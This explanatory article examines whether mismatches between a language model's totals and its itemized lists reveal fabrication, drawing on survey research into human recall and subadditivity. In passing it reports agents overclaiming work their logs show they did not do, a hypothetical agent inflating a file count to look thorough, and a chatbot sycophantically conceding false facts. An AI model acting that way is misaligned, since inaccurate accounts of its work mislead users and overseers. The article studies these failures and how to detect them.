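# Checking a language model's honesty by comparing its totals with its lists

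## The check and the argument behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, sometimes make specific claims without any knowledge or record to support them. An informal way to catch this without an outside source is to take a total that the model has given, ask it to list the items, and count them. Suppose a model answers that a novelist wrote 12 novels and then names 15, or reports that it read 40 files and then names 31. The total and the list cannot both be right. The mismatch may mean that the model made something up, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have caused it.

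An aggregate claim is a single summary figure, such as "12 novels", or a statement of completeness, such as "all files reviewed". An itemized answer lists each member or gives a figure for each part of the whole. A mismatch is a difference between the aggregate claim and the count or sum of the itemized answer.

In August 2025 a journalist asked several chatbots how many US states have the letter R in their names. The right answer is 21. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 34 without giving a list. When the journalist asked for one, it named 22 states, the 21 correct ones plus Wyoming. The gap of 12 between the total and the list reveals an error, but a user could easily look for it in the list, which has only one wrong state, rather than in the total, which is 13 too high. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the correct total of 21, but its list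 wrongly included Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota.

### What can make the numbers differ

When a total doesn't match its list, the obvious explanation is that the model made up the total without counting. Gemini's 34 may be an example, but it may also be a count that went badly wrong, and the answer doesn't show which. Models can also invent the items. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics. The lists mixed real titles with titles that web searches could not find.

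Other mismatches involve no invention. A model may give a correct total but forget some items when it writes the list. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, asked eleven open-weight models to list the members of well-defined sets. The best model scored 36.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong members. Several of the models are small, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. A model may also list the items correctly but miscount them. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, showed GPT-6.1 an image of 173 shapes. The model listed 173 shapes, each matching a different one in the image, but the counts it stated in the same response add up to 188. Models also miscount short lists of plain words. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), when one Qwen model miscounted a list of 11 words, it tended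 to answer 12.

Rounding is more innocent still. A model with 38 files in its record may write "about 40", and few readers would feel deceived.

The last cause is a shift in what counts as an item. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote "diamond" for 258 shapes that the prompt's list of allowed names called squares, so anyone counting the entries marked "square" would have counted too few. In the test of the states, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that 40 states contain an R, then introduced a list of the ten states without a T, but the list had 27. Ten is 50 minus 40, so the total and the list apparently answered different questions. More ordinary cases include whether a novella counts as a novel and whether a file that an agent only searched counts as one it read.

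These causes can also cancel each other out. A model that forgets two real novels and invents two others will produce a list of the right length.

### What the check can be about

The check means something different for different subjects, because a true list does not always exist and the user does not always have it.

For world knowledge, the correct list, if one exists, is outside the model. For example, the International Astronomical Union recognizes 88 constellations, and anyone can look them up. Zhang and colleagues built 1,183 listing questions from sources of this kind, including textbooks, official websites and scientific ontologies, and left out disputed topics such as territorial claims. Few everyday questions have such well-defined answers. A minor novelist's bibliography may exist only in pieces, and cataloguers may disagree about which pseudonymous books to include. The check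 appeals most to users who have no such list, since those who have one can compare the model's answer with it directly.

The case is easier when the model is given a document, because the user has the same text and can return to it after finding a mismatch. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish closed-domain hallucination, which researchers measure against a given source document, from open-domain hallucination, which they measure against everything in the training data.

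When a model reports on its own actions, the list to check against is a log. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, for instance to open files, and the software around it records those actions in a log that the agent does not write. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's own log shows it did not do. Even with a complete log, somebody has to decide what counts as reading a file. The paper uses a lenient rule, under which a file counts as touched once a single line unique to that file has entered the model's context. An agent could therefore touch all 40 files and have seen very little of any of them. Whoever runs the software holds the log, so a user who sees only the final message cannot check the agent's report against it.

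Numerical estimates differ from all of these because no list exists. If a model estimates that a renovation will cost $50,000 and then gives figures for labor, materials and permits that don't add up to that total, the parts are estimates too, so the mismatch is between two sets of judgments. Invoices may eventually supply a true figure, but there is nothing to count when the model is asked. Survey researchers have found similar gaps in people's honest answers too.

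### Fabrication, confabulation, lie and honest error

Researchers use the terms for false answers loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. According to *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), most earlier work conflates hallucination with intentional deception. A mismatch between a model's total and its list raises the question of whether either occurred, so the terms need fixed meanings.

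Fabrication is stating something specific without any knowledge or record to support it, whether or not there is intent to deceive. A fabricated statement can still be true, since a title that a model invents might happen to belong to a real book.

Confabulation is fabrication without intent to deceive, in which the speaker fills a gap with plausible content. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a patient with memory impairments after frontal brain damage, who correctly reported that he was married and had four children. But he said he had been married for four months, when it had been 30 years. When someone asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, which was false. He meant both answers sincerely. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that confabulations can be true, since the same process can produce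 an accurate memory or an inaccurate one. According to *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, some clinical kinds are coherent and internally consistent, so a check that looks for inconsistency could miss them.

In work on language models, "confabulation" has narrower technical senses that conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for confident errors that no rephrasing or change of sampling settings corrects. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", because the model sometimes gives the right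 answer. The broader sense, gap-filling without intent, better suits a mismatch between a total and a list, because one total and one list cannot show how an answer would change under rephrasing.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives four conditions for lying under the traditional definition: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is in a cemetery, though he is sure the comrade is hiding elsewhere. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied because he believed his statement was false and meant the interrogators to believe it.

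Applying this to a model requires a stand-in for belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same factual question three times without pressure, then compare those answers with what it states when the prompt gives it a reason to mislead. If the unpressured answers disagree with each other, they record "no belief" and do not count a lie. By that rule, a model that wavers between 12 and 15 novels without pressure is not lying about either figure.

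An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes and has some grounds for believing. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of the claim that people use 10% of their brains. A model may have seen this stated as fact in training, so it has grounds for the claim even though the claim is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) makes a similar distinction inside the model, between errors that draw on stored knowledge of their subject and errors that don't. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a person named Brenda Johnston may still complete a sentence about her birthplace with "Portland". Miscounting a correct list is an honest error.

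The mismatch between the 40 files and the 31 names could have several causes. An agent that read 31 files, wrote "40" to look thorough and then listed the files truthfully has lied in its total. An agent that had no usable record of the number and supplied a plausible 40 has confabulated. An agent that read 40 and dropped nine from its list has made an honest error. The user sees the same two numbers in each case. In a post about OpenAI's o3-mini, Halstead and Westover describe the same ambiguity in false claims of finished work. They write that when a model shows no reasoning, it can be unclear whether to blame hallucination, sycophancy (a bias towards pleasing the user) or deliberate deception. Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an overclaim so that identifying one requires no inference about intent.

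Asking the model to explain the gap may not help either. Henry's adoption story was such an explanation. The journalist at Gizmodo talked GPT-5 into conceding that neither Vermont nor Oregon contains an R, though both do. The model then revised its total from 20 to 18, which was consistent with the two false concessions.

### The argument in three premises

A related method shows the reasoning behind the check most clearly. To test whether a model had invented a paper's title, Agrawal and colleagues asked it in several independent sessions who wrote the paper, then compared the answers. If the model saw the paper in training, it should give similar names each time, whereas the names for an invented title should vary. They took the idea from investigative interviewing, where detectives are advised to question people separately and ask open questions. An answer to "Describe in detail what the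 suspect was holding" gives an interviewer more to compare than a yes or no about a gun.

Carried over to totals and lists, the argument runs:

1. A reporter with real knowledge draws the total and the list from the same source, so they agree.
2. A reporter without that knowledge makes them up separately, so they disagree.
3. Other causes of disagreement are rare, or one can separate them out.

Premise 1 has exceptions, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that real knowledge was missing. The argument needs premise 3 to keep those exceptions few or recognizable. Together, these two premises limit false alarms, which are mismatches in honest answers. Premise 2 limits misses. If invented totals and invented lists tend to agree, a fabricating model passes the check and the matching numbers falsely reassure the user. How strongly a mismatch suggests fabrication depends on both rates. The likelihood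 ratio combines them and is the number of times more often mismatches appear with fabrication than without it.

The weak point of premise 1 is the phrase "the same source". A model could produce a total by enumeration, which means recalling the instances and counting them, or by estimation, which means inferring a figure from a rate or an impression. Only enumeration ties the total to the list. A reader can also know the number of a novelist's books from a dust jacket and the titles from a shelf, and the two may not match even though both are real knowledge. The same may be true of models. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.0023 on a scale from −1 to 1) between how completely a model listed a set and whether it correctly answered questions about that set. Their questions were multiple-choice and usually combined several operations, such as filtering, counting and comparing,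 so the result does not apply directly to a bare total. Still, it shows that the claim of a shared source needs evidence.

The word "separately" matters in premise 2. The interviewer keeps witnesses apart, and the experiment on references used independent sessions, but in an ordinary chat the list usually follows the total in the same conversation. A model generates each new word from the text already there, so a model that has written "12 novels" may then produce a list to match.

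Premise 3 is more plausible for some subjects than for others. A program can recount a list to expose a miscount, and a follow-up question may reveal that "novels" included novellas. Forgotten items are harder, because without an outside list you can't tell whether the model's list is incomplete or its total is inflated. For estimates, there may be nothing to separate out.

No published experiment appears to have compared totals with lists in answers already known to be honest or invented. Shi and colleagues come closest, but they studied how accurately models report what is in an image, not fabrication. The following sections therefore test the argument's premises against related evidence, including surveys of human recall, experiments on models, and logs of agents at work.

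## Why honest people's totals and itemized answers disagree

Premise 1 can be tested on people. Survey researchers have spent decades asking questions such as how many times someone shopped for groceries last month, and the official US unemployment rate rests partly on answers of this kind. Few respondents have a reason to lie about groceries. For some behaviors, researchers can also use telephone bills, diaries or court records to check which answers are more accurate. People with nothing to hide often give different numbers when asked about a whole and when asked about its parts, which suggests that real knowledge isn't enough to make a total and a list agree.

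### Counting and estimating

*Strategies for Estimating Behavioural Frequency in Survey Interviews* (Conrad, Brown and Cashman, 1998) reports a telephone survey of 106 people across the United States. Interviewers asked how often they had done various things in the past month and, after each answer, how they had arrived at it. Of the answers above zero, 27% came from enumeration, which means recalling and counting individual occasions. One person who reported buying gas three times could place each occasion: that day, a job about ten days earlier, and a time when the tank was nearly empty. Another 36% came from a rate. A respondent who shopped on Fridays answered four, and one who had used a cash machine twice in the past week multiplied by four. General impressions with no number in them produced 18%. Someone who was buying a house had been going to the bank "a lot" and answered eight. The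 researchers could not classify the rest.

These people would respond very differently if the interviewer then asked for a list. The gas buyer has already given one. The Friday shopper could read four dates off a calendar without remembering any of the trips, and the dates would match the total because both come from the same rule. The house buyer has neither a list nor a rate and would have to guess again, so there is no particular reason the new list would contain eight dates.

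People mostly count occurrences when there are few of them. In the same survey, answers based on counting averaged 2.3 occurrences a month, and answers based on general impressions averaged 12.3. Blair and Burton had found the same tendency in 1987. According to Conrad and colleagues' summary of those experiments, respondents counted episodes more often when the question covered one month rather than six, and when they had longer to answer. The wording of the question had a weaker effect, with "How often" drawing more answers in the form of a rate than "How many times" did.

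Response times support what these respondents reported about their methods, which matters because people are not always right about how their own minds work. When they described counting, each additional occurrence added about 0.84 seconds to the response time. When they described recalling a rate, large numbers took no longer than small ones. The totals also differed by method. Those based on a rate clustered at four, eight and twelve, which are weekly rates multiplied by four, and those based on a general impression were often multiples of five. So a round total suggests that someone estimated, but doesn't show that they made it up.

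Whether people count or estimate depends on how similar the events are as well as how many there are. In a study reported in *Autobiographical Memory and the Validity of Retrospective Reports* (Schwarz and Sudman, 1994), Menon had 29 students think aloud while they worked out how often they had done things in the past week. For regular, repetitive behaviors such as washing their hair, they estimated about 90% of the time. For irregular, varied ones such as snacking, they estimated only 24% of the time and otherwise mostly counted. As an event repeats, people forget the details that distinguish one occasion from the next, until they know that it happens daily but can't recall it happening on Tuesday.

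When people report a few distinct events, they often draw the total and the list from the same source. If the events are frequent and similar, people tend to estimate the total from a rate or an impression, and they have to draw the list from another source.

### What honest lists leave out and put in

Conrad and colleagues note that people who count individual episodes are more likely to underreport than overreport, because they forget real episodes more often than they recall ones that didn't happen or that fell outside the period. Since they sometimes make the second kind of error too, even an honest list isn't a reliable minimum.

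They also add things. Smith and Jobe, in another chapter of Schwarz and Sudman's collection, describe an experiment in which 170 people kept diaries of everything they ate and drank for two or four weeks. Up to six weeks later, the participants were asked to list everything they had consumed during the diary period. On average they named only 38% of the items in their diaries, and about a third of the items they named were not in the diaries at all. Even the group with the best recall named just under half of their diary items. Those averages imply that the lists were a little under 60% as long as the diaries, but comparing lengths alone would not separate the omissions from the additions.

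Smith and Jobe suspect that people filled in from general knowledge of their own diets, so someone who usually has toast would list toast. This falls between honest error and confabulation, because the person has real grounds for thinking they probably ate the item but no memory of eating it. Prompting by food group seems to have drawn out plausible foods rather than remembered ones. Participants who worked through food groups did not recall reliably more real items than those who worked through meals or backwards through time, but 38% of what they listed was missing from their diaries, compared with 31% or 32% for the others.

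People also tend to date past events too recently, an error called forward telescoping, so older events get counted in the period under discussion. Neter and Waksberg reported a sign of this in 1964. Respondents asked about only the most recent month reported more events for that month than respondents asked about six months.

Telescoping can happen even when memory is unbiased, as Bradburn, Huttenlocher and Hedges show in Schwarz and Sudman. They assume that people remember dates correctly on average but less precisely as time passes. Suppose a question asks about doctor visits in the past 30 days. If remembered dates for visits 31 days ago scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 11 days, people will wrongly include 46% of those visits. If the standard deviation for visits 29 days ago is 9 days, people will wrongly leave out 45% of them. The difference is tiny for that pair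 of days, but it adds up across all the days on either side of the boundary. In a worked example with a four-day period and memories that quickly become less precise, they calculate that people would report 32% more events than took place.

Sudman and Bradburn had earlier proposed a motive as well: respondents in doubt would rather give too much information than too little. Bradburn and his coauthors found that their data fitted closely enough without this motive.

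Telescoping can inflate a total and a list equally, so that they agree but are both wrong. It produces a mismatch when the person dates an event differently on the two occasions, or when only one of the answers depends on dates. For example, it can distort the Friday shopper's list of actual trips but not the total, because the shopper works that out from "once a week" without recalling any dates.

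### Telephone calls and billing records

Survey designers have often tried to compensate for poor memory by decomposition, replacing one question about a whole with several questions about its parts. Instead of asking how often someone ate out, they ask about fast-food restaurants, Italian restaurants, Chinese restaurants and so on. The answers about the parts reliably add up to more than people report for the whole, and designers who thought forgetting was the main problem considered the higher number more accurate.

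Belli, Schwarz and colleagues (2000), in *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, checked that assumption against telephone bills. They approached 130 employees of the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center, and 87 answered questions about the calls they had made from their office phones. One group estimated their total number of calls from July through December 1995. A second group gave a figure for each month. A third named the three cities they called most in each of three regions of the country, then gave a figure for each city and one for all other cities in each region, 12 figures in all. Two more groups reported on a single week. One of them gave a single total, and the other gave ten figures, one for each morning and afternoon of the five working days. A research assistant collected the questionnaires on the spot so that nobody could look anything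 up.

Respondents then gave the researchers permission to consult their billing records. The table covers the people whose records the researchers found. The bills showed local calls only by month, so the researchers could not check the one-week answers about local calls.

| Calls and period | How the question was put | People | Mean calls on record | Mean calls reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
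| Long-distance, six months | One question | 15 | 82.1 | 72.3 | −11.9% |
| Long-distance, six months | By month | 13 | 37.4 | 67.9 | +81.6% |
| Long-distance, six months | By city | 15 | 85.1 | 183.7 | +115.9% |
| Long-distance, one week | One question | 14 | 3.7 | 8.7 | +135.1% |
| Long-distance, one week | By half-day | 11 | 2.4 | 9.8 | +308.3% |
| Local, six months | One question | 15 | 87.7 | 69.5 | −20.8% |
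| Local, six months | By month | 13 | 72.3 | 208.9 | +188.9% |

Over six months, people who answered a single question reported somewhat too few calls, and people who answered in parts reported far too many. In all six comparisons the study allowed, including those without records, people reported more calls when the question was split into parts, which would be unlikely by chance.

The individual rows are much less reliable than the overall pattern. Each row had only 11 to 15 people, who varied enormously, so many single comparisons were not statistically significant. None of the shortfalls of 11.9% and 20.8% or the excess of 81.6% was distinguishable from zero. The evidence is strongest for local calls by month, followed by long-distance calls by city. The 81.6% excess is also weak because the people in that row reported slightly fewer calls than the people who answered one question, 67.9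 against 72.3. They appear to overreport because they had made less than half as many calls.

The averages also make the single question look more accurate than it was for individuals. The group's average was 11.9% too low, but the typical person was off by 34.6 long-distance calls. Much of that error canceled out in the average because some people guessed high and others low, which doesn't help someone checking one person's total. Decomposition still did worse on this measure, with a typical error of 124.7 long-distance calls when people were asked city by city. For local calls, the typical error was 47.8 with a single question and 154.3 when people were asked month by month.

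Different people answered each version, so Belli and colleagues did not measure any one person's mismatch. An employee who had written "70" and then had to fill in six monthly figures might have made them add up to 70, or noticed that they didn't and changed the 70. The study shows that honest people's totals and itemized answers err in different directions on average, but the check depends on how large a gap would remain if the same person gave both answers.

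A mismatch can arise even without itemizing. Counting everyone who answered, the employees asked one question about one week reported an average of 7.4 long-distance calls, or about 192 over 26 weeks. Those asked one question about six months reported an average of 61.7. Belli and his coauthors attribute such gaps to a general tendency to overestimate small categories and underestimate large ones.

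The discrepancy extends beyond telephone calls. Subadditivity is the pattern in which judgments of the parts sum to more than the judgment of the whole, and psychologists knew it mainly from estimates of probability. Mulford and Dawes (1999), in *Subadditivity in memory for personal events*, found it in people's judgments of how often things had happened in their own lives. It appeared even when the parts did not cover the whole, which is like reporting more calls to Boston and Chicago than to all cities together, an impossible result. They point out that a fairly arbitrary choice of how specific to make the questions can produce widely different reports of the same events.

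### When the parts improve the answer

Other studies found that itemizing brought people closer to the truth. In a 1997 study by Menon, described by Belli and colleagues, participants kept a diary for a week of how often they did three regular things, such as washing their hair, and three irregular ones, such as drinking from a water fountain. They then filled in a questionnaire with or without decomposed questions. Decomposition made the answers more accurate for the irregular behaviors but not for the regular ones, apparently because counting interfered with estimating from a rate, which already worked well.

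Splitting a question into parts can lower people's numbers or raise them. People overreported irregular behaviors when they answered Menon's single questions, and the decomposed questions brought the numbers down. In the telephone study, the decomposed questions pushed the numbers up. The direction seems to depend on whether the smaller questions get people to remember actual occasions. It is hard to count the times you drank from a fountain until something narrows the search to a place or an activity. But counting the local calls you made in September is no easier than counting those you made in half a year, so people who are asked month by month make six guesses instead of one.

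Bradburn and his coauthors report a case in which narrowing the question helped. They asked 115 students at the University of Chicago which movies they had seen on campus, and checked the answers against the published schedule. Students asked about only the last two months named more movies from those months than students asked about the last eight. According to the schedule, the extra movies had been shown in those two months, not earlier in the year.

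Smoking is a harder case to fit in because it is so repetitive. In another chapter of Schwarz and Sudman's book, Means, Swan and colleagues report a study in which 128 smokers logged every cigarette on a hand-held computer for five days and were then asked, without warning, how many they had smoked on particular days. They smoked about 20 a day. For the day before the interview, they were off by about four cigarettes whichever method they used to answer. For the previous Saturday, five days back, the average error was 7.0 cigarettes for smokers who answered as they would in an ordinary survey and 6.6 for those who gave a gut reaction. It was 4.7 for those who divided the day into activities, such as commuting or the time after dinner, and added up the figures, and 4.9 for those who tried to recall each cigarette. Dividing the day by activity may work because smokers know their routines, and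 so know roughly how many cigarettes they smoke in each part. People trying to remember a calendar month's phone calls have no similar divisions to use.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 25 smokers, shows how far apart honest answers can be. Gut reactions averaged 3.5 cigarettes below the recorded number, and sums of the parts averaged 3.5 above it, although the second difference could easily be due to chance in so small a group. Smokers in the larger experiment couldn't tell which method had worked well, since they were about equally confident whichever one they had used.

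Payments are better documented than smoking. Dykema and Schaeffer (2006), in *Using Decomposition as a Questioning Strategy to Improve the Accuracy of Reporting*, compared three telephone surveys of parents about child support payments with court records of the same payments. The first survey asked whether the parent had received all, some or none of the payments due. It asked parents who answered "some" for one total, and the researchers filled in the amount owed for those who answered "all". The second asked about the year month by month. The third followed the way payments vary, asking how many there had been, whether each was for the full amount, and if not, what the amounts were.

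Dykema and Schaeffer conclude that fitting the questions to the structure of the payments made the reports more accurate, but their results varied by group and measure. The third survey had the most exactly correct answers across all parents. Among parents whose records showed at least one payment, the first survey had the most, while the month-by-month survey had the smallest errors by another measure. Dykema and Schaeffer describe these differences as tendencies that were not statistically significant. They also found no general tendency for parents with payments on record to overreport them, so asking about parts does not always inflate reports as it did in the telephone study. Child support payments are fewer than phone calls and matter much more to the person receiving them.

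Their third survey also contains a small version of the check. For regular payments, the interviewer worked out the year's total from the parent's answers, read it back and asked whether it was correct. If the two didn't match, the parent could correct one of them, and nobody had to decide whether the parent had been dishonest.

Decomposition most clearly improves estimates of quantities that people never knew, and so can't recall. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students for figures such as the number of pounds of tobacco produced in the United States in 1969. Half estimated the figure directly. The other half estimated components, such as the population, the percentage who smoked cigarettes and the number they smoked each day, which the researchers then combined. Across 13 comparisons, the decomposed estimates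 were significantly more accurate in nine and worse in one. The gains were largest where the students knew least. In one group, the median direct estimate of tobacco production was off by a factor of 103, and the median decomposed estimate by a factor of 2.1. Decomposition made almost no difference for the number of American families, which students could estimate fairly well directly.

This result differs from the telephone result because Armstrong and colleagues deliberately chose parts that people knew more about than the whole. A student with no idea how much tobacco the country grows has a reasonable idea of its population, whereas someone who can't remember six months of calls doesn't remember September any better. The tobacco figures also show that a large gap between two estimates need not indicate dishonesty, since an honest student who answered both ways could easily have produced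 totals that differed fiftyfold.

### Which number is nearer the truth

One experiment used nearly the same sequence as the check, with the total first and the items afterwards. Bruce and Read, whose study Means and her coauthors describe in Schwarz and Sudman, showed people a list of words from several categories and asked how many belonged to each, such as animals. The participants then named all the animals they could remember and estimated the number again. The second estimate was typically less accurate than the first, and participants seem to have let their incomplete lists guide it. So when a list has fewer items than the total, changing the total to match can make it less accurate.

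Counting also works poorly for people who didn't experience the episodes themselves. In *Predicting Others' Behavioral Frequencies*, Bickart, Phillips and colleagues had 90 couples plan a vacation. Each partner first spent 20 minutes alone at a computer browsing hotels, restaurants and activities, and the computer recorded every option they opened. After the couple talked, each partner said how many options the other had looked at. People tended to answer too low, and they were less accurate when told to count than when told to estimate. Those who counted could include only the options that had come up in conversation or that they could otherwise recall.

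A list is therefore the better guide when the items are few, distinct and irregular, as car repairs are, and the person listing them was there. The total is better when it can be calculated from a stable rate. Schaeffer gives the example of annual earnings. Someone on a constant monthly salary can multiply one paycheck by 12 and be almost exactly right, while someone who moves in and out of work has to go through the year job by job. When events are frequent and alike and the person doesn't know a rate, both numbers are guesses, so a mismatch between them isn't evidence of dishonesty and doesn't show which number to discard.

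The direction of the gap is informative too. Honest people usually name too few instances when asked to list them, but when they estimate a figure for each part, the figures often add up to too much. A renovation estimate whose parts come to more than its total therefore gives little cause for suspicion. If a person reported 40 files and then named 31, it would look like ordinary forgetting. Reporting 12 novels and then listing 15 titles is odder, because forgetting makes lists shorter, but the food diaries show that honest people also add plausible items.

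How well forgetting explains a language model's incomplete list depends on what information the model still has. A person trying to remember six months of phone calls has to rely on memory, but an agent that has just read 40 files may still have all 40 names in its context. If it does, forgetting is a less likely explanation for a list of only 31.

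## How estimation makes the parts exceed the whole

Psychologists have several explanations for subadditivity, the pattern that Belli and his coauthors found in reports of telephone calls, and none requires dishonesty. But the explanations differ on what widens the gap between the total and the sum of the parts, and so on how large a gap an honest person might produce.

### Lost information

In Fiedler and Armbruster's category-split model (1994), the gap comes from forgetting how many things belonged to each category. *Judging a Group by Sampling Members* (Hofmann and Windschitl, 2008) describes one of the original experiments, in which people looked at squares, triangles and other shapes. Those who then gave separate numbers for upward-pointing and downward-pointing triangles reported more triangles in total than those who gave one number for all the triangles.

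Someone who remembers everything estimates each category correctly. Someone who remembers nothing has no reason to give one category a higher number than another, so all their estimates equal the average category size. Most people are somewhere in between, so their estimates shift part of the way toward the average, making small categories too large and large ones too small. Splitting a large category into several small ones therefore raises the estimated total for its members.

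Hofmann and Windschitl tested this on University of Iowa students, who played a reporter questioning 27 members of a city committee about a plan to raise the fees that church members pay to use a park. The members appeared on a screen one at a time, 15 in favor and 12 against. The supporters all belonged to one church. Some students saw 12 opponents who all belonged to a second church, while others saw 5 opponents from one church, 4 from another and 3 from a third.

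The model predicts what students would report if they had forgotten the numbers completely. With two churches, the average size is 13.5, so they would report 13.5 opponents. With four churches, the average is 6.75, so they would report three times that, or 20.25.

In the first of two studies, students who saw one opposing church reported 11.63 opponents on average, close to the true 12. Students who saw three opposing churches gave average figures of 5.91, 5.44 and 4.74, which add up to 16.09. Each of those figures lies roughly halfway between the true number and 6.75. The reported number of supporters fell from 14.53 with one opposing church to 12.12 with three, as the model predicts for a group far above the average size. Students who saw three opposing churches therefore reported more opponents than supporters. Hofmann and Windschitl found nearly the same thing in their second study.

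The students met the opponents already divided by church, whereas the experiment with triangles changed only the question. The triangle experiment is more like the honesty check, because a user who asks a model to break down a total also decides how finely to break it down.

### Bringing the parts to mind

Tversky and Koehler proposed a different explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A homeowner asked how likely a renovation is to run over budget may not think of old wiring. If the question names wiring, late deliveries and changes of plan, the homeowner thinks of evidence for each, and the probabilities given for the separate causes may add up to more than the first answer.

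The theory calculates a hypothesis's judged probability by dividing its support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, by that support plus the support for the alternative. Suppose three builders are equally likely to win a contract, and each has a support of 1 when named. "One of the other two" is vaguer and brings less to mind, so its support is only 1.5 instead of 2. Each builder's judged probability is then 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4, and the three probabilities add up to 1.2.

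Two complementary judgments still sum to 1. The first builder gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4, and "one of the other two" gets 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 0.6, because both probabilities are calculated from the same two amounts of support. If the question names both rivals, their support rises toward 2 and the first builder's probability falls toward 1/3. Support theory therefore predicts that the wording of a question affects the judged probability even when the event stays the same.

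According to *Support Theory*, subadditivity is stronger in judgments of probability than in judgments of frequency. The check mostly concerns frequencies, such as how many files an agent read, but Mulford and Dawes found subadditivity there too, in people's counts of events from their own lives.

### Misreading a noisy memory

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2014) showed that random errors can produce subadditivity even if a person otherwise follows the rules of probability exactly. In their model, the errors push estimates of small probabilities up and estimates of large ones down instead of averaging out.

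Suppose someone remembers 200 lunches, and each memory has a mark showing whether the lunch was at a restaurant. To estimate how often they ate out, they read all the marks and count the restaurant lunches. They misread each mark with the same small probability d, whether or not it indicates a restaurant.

Let P be the true proportion of restaurant lunches. On average, the person correctly reads a fraction 1 − d of those, and mistakes a fraction d of the remaining lunches for restaurant ones. The expected estimate is therefore:

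P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

If P is one half, the two kinds of error cancel. If P is below one half, more home lunches are mistaken for restaurant lunches than the other way around, so the estimate is too high. If P is above one half, the estimate is too low.

Now divide the restaurant lunches among n restaurants, so that the true proportions for the separate restaurants add up to P. The person estimates each one in the same way, and each estimate includes its own d. Together, they come to:

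(1 − 2d)P + nd

The estimate for all restaurants together includes only one d. Subtracting it leaves an average excess of (n − 1)d.

If the person misreads one mark in 20 (d = 0.05) and there are six restaurants, the excess is 5 × 0.05, or 0.25. Suppose they ate at each restaurant 20 times and had the other 80 lunches at home. Asked about restaurants in general, they would report 118 lunches on average, close to the true 120. Asked about one restaurant, they would recognize 19 of the 20 lunches there but mistakenly count 9 of the other 180, for an estimate of 28. Six such estimates add up to 168. The gap of 50 lunches is a quarter of the 200 in memory.

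The gap grows with the number of parts even if the person's memory gets no worse. If the same 120 lunches were spread evenly over 12 restaurants, the estimates would add up to 228, more than the number of lunches in the person's memory. A user can therefore create a larger mismatch by asking for a finer breakdown.

Two complementary events are an exception. Adding the expected estimates for P and 1 − P gives:

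(1 − 2d)P + d + (1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d = (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1

In the example, the person would report 118 restaurant lunches, which is two too few, and 82 home lunches, which is two too many, so the estimates add up to exactly 200. They still exceed the person's own estimate of the whole by (n − 1)d, because a person who misread 5% of the marks would put the whole, which is every lunch, at only 95%. If there are three exhaustive possibilities instead of two, the estimates sum to 1 + d.

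Costello and Watts argue that support theory doesn't explain why complementary judgments sum to 1, because unpacking alone wouldn't produce that result and the theory needs a separate assumption to get it. Their own evidence comes from adding people's estimates for the probabilities of A and B, then subtracting their estimates for "A and B" and "A or B". The result should be zero. In the noise model, two of the estimates contribute +d and the other two contribute −d, so the errors cancel. In data from two experiments, the combined estimates averaged close to zero. Such close cancellation would be surprising if people relied on unrelated rules of thumb.

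The committee experiment is harder to explain with the noise model. Misreading moves an estimate for 15 supporters toward half of the 27 members, or 13.5, but can't move it below that. Under this model, the number of churches the opponents belong to also shouldn't matter. Yet students who saw opponents from three churches reported only 12.12 supporters, as the category-split model predicts. Random misreading may well contribute to subadditivity, but it doesn't seem to be the only cause.

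These explanations all apply to answers that give a figure for each part, such as a renovation budget. They don't explain why someone who said an author wrote 12 novels would name 15, because naming a title doesn't involve estimating a number.

### Whether language models do the same

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found the human pattern in four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked the models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero. One expression adds the probability of A to the probability of "B but not A", then subtracts the probability of "A or B". The two parts make up the whole exactly, so a result above zero is subadditivity.

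As with people, the size of the error depended on how many more probabilities an expression added than it subtracted. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully consistent.

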